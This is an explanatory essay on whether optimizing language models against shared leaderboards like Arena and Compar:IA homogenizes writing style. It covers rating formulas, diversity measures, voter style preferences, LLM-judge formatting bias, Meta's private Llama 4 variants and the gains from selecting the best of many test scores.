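# Will optimizing AI models against shared leaderboards homogenize human expression?

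## Shared leaderboards and how diversity of expression is measured

In machine learning, a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by a score. It becomes a shared leaderboard when many developers try to raise their models' scores on it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, compete on several of these leaderboards at once. The same few models now produce text for hundreds of millions of users, according to *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026). If developers all try to raise the same scores, their models may come to write alike, and the people who write with those models may then do the same.

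The worry that shared leaderboards will homogenize human expression is a chain of five claims: a leaderboard rewards certain features of an answer, developers train their models to show those features, the models' outputs become more alike as a result, people who use the models then write more like one another, and the change lasts even after the tools or habits change.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. Voters might care only whether an answer is correct, so their votes wouldn't favor any style. A developer might treat the ranking as advertising and train for something else. Two companies can pursue the same score in different ways and end up with models that write differently. Writers may rework what a model gives them, or return to their old habits when they stop using it. If models write alike because they learned from the same web pages, people's prose may well converge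 even though the leaderboard didn't cause it, and a better leaderboard might not fix the problem.

### How a leaderboard works

The older kind of leaderboard uses a fixed test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides such a benchmark into a problem, a dataset with separate training and evaluation examples, a metric, and a public ranking. In MNIST, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is the share of evaluation images that a model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87 percent, so the test hardly separates them any more. A standard test for language models has been MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology executives recite their company's MMLU score to shareholders. Such a score doesn't directly measure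 prose, and the pressure to raise it gives developers little reason to favour one style of writing over another.

Open-ended requests, such as one for a condolence letter, have no answer key, so a leaderboard needs a judge to assess the answers. On an arena, the users are the judges. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, a free website now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast while the names are visible do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Other leaderboards use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, usually to a fixed list of prompts. This is cheaper, but Hardt warns in a Max Planck Institute essay that such judges are biased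 in their own favour.

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each language model gets a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. Only the difference between strengths matters, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Published ratings convert these strengths to the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a win probability of about 91 percent, according to the online guide *Foundation Model Engineering*. On that scale, the probability that a model rated a beats a model rated b is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

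*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the ratings for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 22nd with 1488. Given the 39-point gap, Gemini's answer should beat Kimi's about 56 percent of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Such a narrow margin gives developers a reason to care about small, widespread preferences. A feature that wins a few more votes in a hundred can lift a model past a dozen competitors, and that feature may well be stylistic. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that Arena published under its earlier name, LMArena, includes a style-control extension that estimates how length and formatting relate to votes and removes that contribution. A single rating also obscures disagreement. When 44 voters in a hundred prefer the other answer, the formula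 treats their choice as random variation around one shared ranking, and the published rating does not record whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

Arena votes also measure only relative preference. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters became harder to please, and the share of "both are bad" verdicts for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. An arena ranking can thus show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether they like either. It would still put one model first if all the models wrote the same way.

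### How benchmarks came to steer the field

Machine learning came to rely on shared tests over several decades. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the practice to Bell Labs around 1960, where Bill Highleyman and a colleague had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and later mailed copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. Until then, each laboratory had tested its methods on its own data. The shared cards showed how much results depended on that data. One technique, whose inventors had reported 78.4 percent accuracy on hand-printed characters, reached 19.6 percent on Highleyman's.

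Funding conditions made the habit permanent. The American defence research agency DARPA had lost faith in AI researchers' grand promises. When it resumed funding in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne required projects to follow the Common Task Framework, which consisted of a precisely defined task, shared data, and scoring by a neutral government institute. Some laboratories began testing their systems every hour. At about the same time, a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and ranking algorithms by their test results became routine well beyond DARPA's projects, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts.

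In 2006 Netflix announced the Netflix Prize, a million dollars for a program that could predict customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own. About 40,000 teams entered, and a live public leaderboard ranked them. The team that won in 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the team but never used the result, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work. This was a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become a worse measure once people make it their target.

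Researchers disagree about how competing on shared benchmarks has affected the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks favour a scientific monoculture. Methods such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines faded quickly after about 2014, which Koch and Peterson attribute partly to tests that suit deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale. Hardt accepts most of the criticisms but defends benchmarks on their record. Models that rank high on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, also rank high on many other datasets, even though their raw scores do not carry over. In that case, researchers competing on one test did find methods that were better in general.

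Both sides of the monoculture debate are arguing about how researchers choose methods, and a field can settle on one method, the large neural network, without its models producing the same sentences. The monoculture argument makes it more plausible that developers follow leaderboards, but it doesn't establish how this affects the text their models produce. LMArena tells its voters that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release, but LMArena sells evaluations to those developers, so it has an interest in this being true.

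### How developers train a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, and a leaderboard can influence some stages more easily than others. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model may follow a user's question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

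Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into an assistant by continuing its training on a much smaller set of example instructions with suitable answers. In preference optimization, people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they choose, often using a reward model, a second network trained to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards correctness instead of human preference. The model attempts a question such as how many divisors 196 has, a program compares its answer with the correct one, nine, and the training makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

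An arena vote and a piece of preference data are both choices between two answers, so a developer who wants a higher arena rating can train directly on that kind of choice. Developers can likewise train on checkable answers to raise scores on fixed tests. But models may start to become similar much earlier. Sourati and colleagues argue that learning to predict text already favours common patterns, because dominant languages and viewpoints are overrepresented in the training text, and that later training amplifies the effect. If they are right, models would be somewhat alike even without leaderboards, and the case against leaderboards has to rest on the similarity they add.

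### Within a model, between models, among people

Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. Between-model diversity is how much different models' answers to that prompt differ. Collective diversity is how much the texts of a group of writers differ from each other, regardless of the quality of each text. Below, homogenization means a fall in between-model or collective diversity.

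Diversity within a model and diversity between models can vary independently. Suppose one model answers every request for a joke with the same knock-knock joke and another always gives the same pun about a dentist. Neither has any within-model diversity, yet the two differ completely. If both instead draw at random from the same hundred jokes, each offers plenty of variety, but a user gains nothing by switching. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, study sameness within models and suggest that reducing it may also reduce sameness between models. That is a reasonable hope, but it has to be measured, because models can each become more varied while still producing the same range of answers.

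Collective diversity can fall while every text gets better. For example, four people might each write a letter to their town council. Unaided, they complain about bus fares, the closed library, flooding and empty shops, and a reader scores the letters 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. With help from a model, they write clearer letters that score 7, 7, 7 and 8, but three are now about the empty shops and one is about the library. The average score has risen from 5 to 7.25, but the council no longer hears about bus fares or flooding. A reader who scores one letter at a time can't notice this, and each writer has good reason to be satisfied.

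### Putting numbers on diversity

To compare meanings, researchers use a model to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity treats two of these lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, though real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. A similarity score means little by itself, because two letters to the same council will resemble each other whoever writes them. A study therefore needs a null baseline, the similarity to expect if the effect in question were absent. Researchers also dispute how high the similarity must be before two answers count as the same.

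Entropy measures how evenly texts spread over a set of ideas. If a share p of the texts expresses a given idea, that idea contributes −p log₂ p, and the sum over all ideas is the entropy H, in bits. The effective number of ideas, 2^H, is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy. The four unaided letters have an entropy of 2 bits, or four effective ideas. The assisted letters split three to one between two topics, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, or about 1.75 effective ideas. The effective number is below two because one topic is more common than the other.

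Surprisal applies the same logarithm to the probability of a single word. If a language model assigns a word probability p, the word's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A word with a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits, while "time" after "once upon a" has almost none. Text with low average surprisal is predictable to the model that supplied the probabilities.

The moving-average type-token ratio measures variety of vocabulary within a text. A plain type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words, but it falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. To correct for this, a program computes the ratio inside a window of fixed length, slides the window along one word at a time, and averages the results. "The cat and the dog and the bird" has five different words out of eight, so its plain ratio is 0.63, while its average with a four-word window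 is 0.85. A high value means that a text repeats few words within a short stretch, but it does not show that two writers differ, since both could score high with identical texts.

None of these measures exactly matches what readers notice. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs, all from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, differed meaningfully. Embedding measures correlated with the majority verdict at about 0.8 and vocabulary measures at about 0.65. LLM judges reached 0.9 or above when the researchers told them what counts as a real difference for each type of task. The study is small, and its human judges agreed least often about creative writing, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

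### Style, ideas and the uses of uniformity

Vocabulary is the weaker guide to diversity of ideas partly because people can reword a thought without changing it. Jain and colleagues found that models given the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" default to rivers. "Time is a river" and "our hours slide downstream" express the same idea with no words in common. Conversely, scientific articles follow the same order of sections in the same impersonal prose but can contradict each other's findings. Convergence in style is therefore weak evidence that ideas have converged.

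Style still matters in its own right. Sourati and colleagues, who treat language, perspective and reasoning as separate dimensions of diversity, point out that dropped function words, repetition and misspellings can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease. A model that corrects them removes evidence a doctor could use.

In many situations, though, people want uniformity. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so any variety in the replies is error. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and a model that always picks Spain is correct but narrow. Solutions to a math problem should reach the same result but can usefully differ in method. Jain and colleagues sort tasks into eight categories along these lines, from single facts to creative writing and advice. Shared standards also help people work together. Highleyman's cards were useful because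 every laboratory had the same ones. Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect. An applicant who writes in a second language may be glad to sound like everyone else. A study that averages over factual questions and short stories mixes agreement that users want with agreement that they may not want, so its result is hard to interpret.

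## What wins votes on Compar:IA, the French government's leaderboard

A shared leaderboard can pull models toward one style only if its voters favor that style. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) looks for such preferences in 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture runs with the state's digital directorate. The study, published on 30 September 2026, ranks 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and Farzana and Benavent are at Université Paris Dauphine.

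### The votes and what the voters saw

Compar:IA opened to the public in October 2024 and works much like Arena. Visitors can chat with two unnamed models for several turns before choosing a winner or declaring a tie. The site chose both models at random in 72 percent of the votes, and the visitor chose the pair in 19 percent. The researchers dropped ties, kept one vote per conversation, and ranked only models with at least 100 votes.

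About 11 percent of conversations continued after the vote, so the stored text includes answers the voter had not yet seen. Counting those answers would distort the measurements, because people may talk longer with models they like, which would make the extra length a result of the preference instead of a reason for it. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore measured only what each model had written by the time of the vote. They also removed reasoning notes that a model had marked as separate from its answer.

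In this text they counted bold passages, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji. They also measured length in tokens, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. For vocabulary they used the moving-average type-token ratio with a 50-token window, which was almost unrelated to answer length in these data.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model explains a vote by the strengths of the two models, a and b, and nothing else. The researchers added one term for each feature of the answers:

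P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …))

For example, d₁ could be the amount of bold in A's answer minus the amount in B's. The unit is one standard deviation, a typical size for such differences across all the votes. The coefficient γ₁ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. If both answers contain the same amount of bold, d₁ is zero and the term disappears. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the coefficients together.

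Leaving the models' strengths out of the formula would exaggerate the link between bold and winning, because some good models always use a lot of bold and all their wins would be attributed to it. Without the strengths, one standard deviation more bold goes with 29.1 percent higher odds of winning. With the strengths and all the other features included, the odds are 11.0 percent higher.

### Which features go with winning

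The table shows how much the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation. The first column uses a separate formula for each formatting feature, the second uses one formula with all five, and the third adds length and language to that formula.

| Feature | Alone | All formatting | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
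| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates for formatting shrink when the formula includes several features at once, because those features tend to occur together. Long answers usually have more headers, lists and bold, so the estimate for a feature entered alone includes some of the advantage associated with the others. We therefore can't tell from the data how much of the advantage comes from headers and how much from lists. The final estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The results for bold and varied vocabulary are the most consistent when the researchers change the formula or the sample. Readability adds almost nothing.

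Odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so two evenly matched models have odds of 1. If one model's vocabulary is one standard deviation more varied, its odds rise to 1.168 and its probability of winning rises to 1.168/2.168, or about 53.9 percent. The same calculation gives 52.6 percent for bold text and 52.0 percent for length.

These advantages are small in a single vote. Adding length and language to the formula raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5 to 64.2 percent. But leaderboard margins are also small. On the chess scale, 16.8 percent higher odds are equal to about 27 points (400 × log₁₀(1.168) ≈ 27), and in November 2026 only 39 points separated first place from 22nd on Arena. The comparison gives a rough sense of what a developer could gain from style, though a model would need that vocabulary advantage over its average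 opponent to gain all 27 points, and Arena's voters may not share French tastes.

Bold text is also less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. One standard deviation more bold goes with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning when the voter made only one request, but just 3.1 percent higher odds in longer conversations. The figure for vocabulary barely changes, from 16.2 to 13.7 percent. Bold may help people navigate an answer when they have little else to judge by. But visitors decide for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. When the researchers sorted requests by task, using rough keyword rules, bold was associated with winning in eight of nine tasks, including requests for a piece of writing, but not in translation.

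### More varied words, more similar answers

Voters seem to prefer answers with less repetitive vocabulary. This preference favors variety within each answer, but models can become more alike even as that variety increases.

Suppose one model's condolence letters use the word "loss" four times and another's use "grief" four times. Voters prefer less repetition, so both developers train for it, and both models now use "loss", "grief", "sorrow" and "absence" once each. Each model's letters are more varied, but the two models now share all four words, when before they shared none. Diversity between models has fallen because each developer responded sensibly to the same votes.

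The study by Zilinskas and colleagues shows that every developer who wants a higher raw rating has an incentive to push their models in the same direction, because the formula has a single coefficient for each feature, averaged over all voters. The study did not measure how similar the models were to one another, so it can't show whether they have become more alike.

Models converge when those with the least of a feature gain the most by adding it. If every developer instead added the same amount of bold, their models would differ as much as before. Length fits the pattern for convergence. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation more length goes with 44.6 percent higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3 percent among longer ones. Terse models therefore seem to have much more to gain from writing longer answers than wordy models do, which would narrow the range between them. Vocabulary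 follows the opposite pattern, with 4.5 percent higher odds among shorter answers and 16.5 percent among longer ones.

It is also unclear what voters like about varied vocabulary. The association persists, at 11.7 to 13.3 percent, when the researchers leave out common function words or capitalised words, or use another measure of variety. But an answer full of precise technical terms also scores high for variety, so voters may be rewarding its precision.

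### Why the associations are not causal

These figures don't show whether adding bold to an answer would win it more votes. It would if formatting sways voters whatever the content, or if it makes answers better by making them easier to follow. But formatting might merely accompany good answers, because the developers who train the most capable models also train them to format heavily. In that case, adding bold would not win votes, and the leaderboard would give developers no real reason to do it. Even then, a reward model trained on these votes could learn to favor bold, because it learns whatever predicts a choice.

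Length is the hardest feature to interpret, since a longer answer may simply be more complete. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant, and people voted on the results. The longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and three more days of training time. The agent that improved most, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had at first produced a model whose median answer was 61 tokens, or about three sentences, which is too short for many questions. After the second round, the median was 508 tokens, and the model trailed a reference assistant from the chipmaker Nvidia by 35 rating points, down from 207. Those ratings already adjust for length and formatting, so the gain probably reflects more than a taste for long answers.

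The Compar:IA data can't distinguish between these explanations. Models that use more formatting have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but that is consistent with all of the explanations. The released data has no user identifiers, so the researchers couldn't check whether a few enthusiastic voters account for much of the pattern. They call for an experiment in which an arena randomly varies the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

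### What adjustment does to the ranking

The strengths that the formula gives each model form an adjusted ranking, an estimate of how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style. The full adjustment moves 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, falls 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rises 43. Compar:IA's public site has its own adjustment for length and formatting, which is on by default. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with that adjustment and 47th without it, while Mistral Medium ranked 28th with it and second without it.

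Those moves look plausible to anyone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the better model. To test the adjustment without relying on that belief, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. Adjusting for style moved the ranking further from measured capability, the opposite of what we would expect if style were pure bias. For the 38 models also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad capability score from the research group Epoch AI, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation on each of six narrower benchmarks.

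The differences are too uncertain to show that adjustment made the ranking worse. Some comparisons use only ten models, and the Epoch comparison includes neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium. Still, the test is evidence against the idea that adjustment removes only decoration and leaves the true ranking. Adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, so the researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

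### Style control on Arena

The method, style control, comes from Arena. LMSYS, the academic group that then ran the site, introduced it in *Does style matter?* (August 2024) with four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between two answers by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 ≈ 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1020 ≈ 0.02).

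On Arena, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Adjusting for these features moved xAI's small model Grok-2-mini from sixth place to 18th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth. On Compar:IA, bold has a larger estimate than length. The two studies scale their features differently, so their coefficients aren't directly comparable, but other data suggest that the relative importance of length and formatting is unstable. When Huang and colleagues applied Arena's method to their own votes, lists and bold had the largest coefficients in the first round and length did in the second, though each round had only about a thousand votes. Voters in all three arenas tend to choose longer and more formatted answers, but the feature with the largest estimated effect varies.

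Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. But in August 2025 Arena went back to ranking search assistants without it, because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. For ordinary chat, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in votes up to July 2025, so voters didn't seem to be tiring of long, formatted answers.

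A developer who cares about the default ranking now gains less from padding and bold text than in early 2024. But the adjustment covers only four features, and neither vocabulary nor tone is among them. Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes an experiment in which a language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64 percent of the time against neutral ones and 78 percent against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. When Arena added tone and emoji to the formula, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, whose tone is more subdued, rose. Arena planned to extend this adjustment to all its categories, but the style control that Huang and colleagues reproduced in October 2026 still had the original four features. A developer who can test private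 versions of a model on the site, as Meta did, could find out which tone wins before releasing one.

Style control also doesn't adjust for the ideas in an answer. If two answers both compare time to a river but differ in length and use of bold, the formula corrects for those differences but not for the shared comparison. It also doesn't adjust for typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text.

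Even for the features it covers, style control can't detect convergence. It measures style differences between two answers, so when both are equally long and use the same amount of bold text, every style term is zero. If all models adopted the same format, the raw and adjusted rankings would coincide. Someone who looked only at the gap between the rankings might conclude that style no longer mattered.

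### LLM judges and formatted text

The Compar:IA data can't replace an experiment that varies only the formatting, but such an experiment is easy to run with an LLM judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had a language model answer 50 questions twice each, once in plain prose and once with headers, lists and bold. The content was the same, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. Five judges saw every pair in both orders, so any preference for the answer on the left would cancel out. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one.

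Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B +0.40. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to neutral, at +0.10. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict helped somewhat, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro to +0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4 to +0.49. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may behave differently.

Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which version would appear first, and they chose the formatted one 57 percent of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time. Soumik concludes that the model judges are biased and not just responding to better readability. The gap is wide enough to make that likely for most of them, but there were only two human annotators, and they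 agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs.

The human figure of 57 percent is less reassuring than it looks. It comes from only 60 verdicts, so people may have no preference. But if it is accurate, people favor one answer over another with identical content by odds of about 4 to 3.

LLM judges and people also weigh other qualities differently. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang et al., 2025) compared six LLM judges with the votes of Arena users on 5,000 requests. All six gave more weight to bold text than the users did. The users gave more weight to length, creativity and how engaging an answer was. A developer who replaces voters with an LLM judge may therefore reward formatting more and originality less. The differences between judges and users disappeared for technical questions, although the smaller sample made them harder to detect there.

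LLM judges' preference for formatting is weakest in creative writing. In Soumik's test, it ranged there from +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.45 for GPT-4o, which preferred plain prose, while three of the five judges scored +0.95 or more on mathematics. Preferences for markup are therefore a poor guide to how LLM judges might make stories or poems more alike. But Maia Polo and colleagues found that the six judges in their study differed from human preferences in largely the same ways, and they suspect similar training is the cause. Switching judges may therefore not give developers a very different target.

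## Meta's 27 private test models on Chatbot Arena

If voters favor certain styles, developers have a reason to train for them, but may not do so. The best-documented case of a developer apparently doing so is Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, Meta credited Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, with a rating of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena), but the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version".

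### The version that voters saw

The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the experimental version's expressive tone and emoji. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons between the experimental version and other models, which it calls battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji.

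LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April. Meta's spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company tries "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on the arena, according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena had no specific rule against customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta did not say that the rating didn't apply to the model people could download.

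The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews reported that several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 30-place gap between the two versions can't be attributed to style alone, because they may differ in other ways. Meta may also have wanted a chattier model for its own apps, not just for the ranking. Still, Meta tuned a model for conversation, cited that model's rating in the launch announcement, and released a different model to the public.

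### Counting the private models

Meta had tested many more versions before the launch. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They traced 27 private models on the main arena to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the separate arena for images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

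These counts rely on the models' answers about their own identity, which are not always reliable. Some attributions to Meta rest on a single answer, and several of LMArena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers also could not identify the makers of 14 other models. But these problems can't easily account for the scale of Meta's testing, and LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. It objected that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more.

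Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site showed their model to voters less often than rival models. LMArena had its own reputation to defend, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

Changes at the top of the ranking also suggest that developers were testing several models in parallel. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could have developed a new model that quickly, so Google must have had several versions ready.

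### Publishing only the best score

A developer who tests several variants and publishes only the best score can gain in two ways. Each rating depends on a limited number of votes, so the highest one is often partly luck. Some variants may also appeal more to voters, and those tend to score higher.

Singh and colleagues simulated this choice, but their paper gives two different results. A summary of the findings puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text and the appendix put it at about 50 points from 20. The appendix gives this formula for the average gain from N variants:

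gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

σ_true is the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings, and σ_noise is the typical error in a measured rating, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If σ_true is 20 points, the formula gives a gain of about 51 points from 20 variants, in line with the lower claim.

The approximation √(2 ln N) is too high. For 27 variants it gives 2.57, but the best of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average only 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The table uses the exact averages and assumes 3,000 votes per variant.

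| Variants tested | Best draw, in standard deviations | Gain if variants are identical | Gain if true ratings vary by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12 points | 39 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 47 points |

Picking the best of ten variants would gain a developer 100 points only if the variants' measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is large for versions of one model.

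In its reply, Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. That estimate is close to the table's figure for identical variants. Arena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. This criticism is fair, and it concerns the main disagreement, which is how much private variants differ. Only the developers and Arena have the ratings that would settle it.

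Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real arena. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena answered that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer can still pick the luckier score, which was the researchers' point. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though even that gap is not much larger than chance could produce.

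Lucky scores make the ranking less fair but hardly affect the style of the models, because luck doesn't change how a model writes. If the versions' true ratings vary by 20 points, however, about nine tenths of the gain from picking the top scorer is real and would persist with new votes. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But voters' tastes, including any for bold text or a cheerful tone, then help decide which version the public gets.

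### How selection changes style

A developer can end up with a more heavily formatted model without deciding to add formatting. Suppose a company tests 27 variants that differ at random, and formatting has a correlation of 0.3 with the score. The highest score will be, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is 0.3, the winner's formatting will be, on average, 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. A variant at that level is more heavily formatted than about 73 percent of the variants.

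After a single round, the winner would still use less formatting than average about a quarter of the time, because its score depends mostly on other things. But if the company builds 27 new variants around each winner, and they vary as much as the first set did, the average shift toward more formatting grows to 1.2 standard deviations after two rounds and 3 after five.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. On Compar:IA, the correlation between formatting and rating was 0.60, but that figure comes from models made by many companies, which differ in much more than style. Nobody outside Meta knows how the 27 variants scored, how they differed in style, or whether the experimental Maverick was one of them. Repeated selection could produce a model that writes like the experimental Maverick, but so could deliberate training.

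### Training on arena data

A developer can also train on the arena's conversations. Companies that serve their own models receive every request the site sends them, and private testing brings in more. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all arena data and Google 19.2 percent. Some requests repeat, so old ones help predict new ones. In Cohere's records, 7.3 percent of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

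To see how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The first copy's training examples included no Arena conversations, the second's included 30 percent and the third's 70 percent. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. All three copies received the same amount of training.

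They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the arena. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first copy won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the second 42.7 percent and the third 49.9 percent. The third copy's win rate was 26.4 percentage points higher than the first's, a relative increase of 112 percent. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the arena data did not improve their scores on that test.

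Arena replied that a 112 percent gain on ArenaHard does not mean a 112 percent gain on the arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an LLM judge, with no human votes. This is correct, although Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6 percent correlation with the arena's ranking. The flat MMLU score also doesn't prove that the model learned only superficial tricks, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model has become better at answering open-ended requests, which is what most of its users need.

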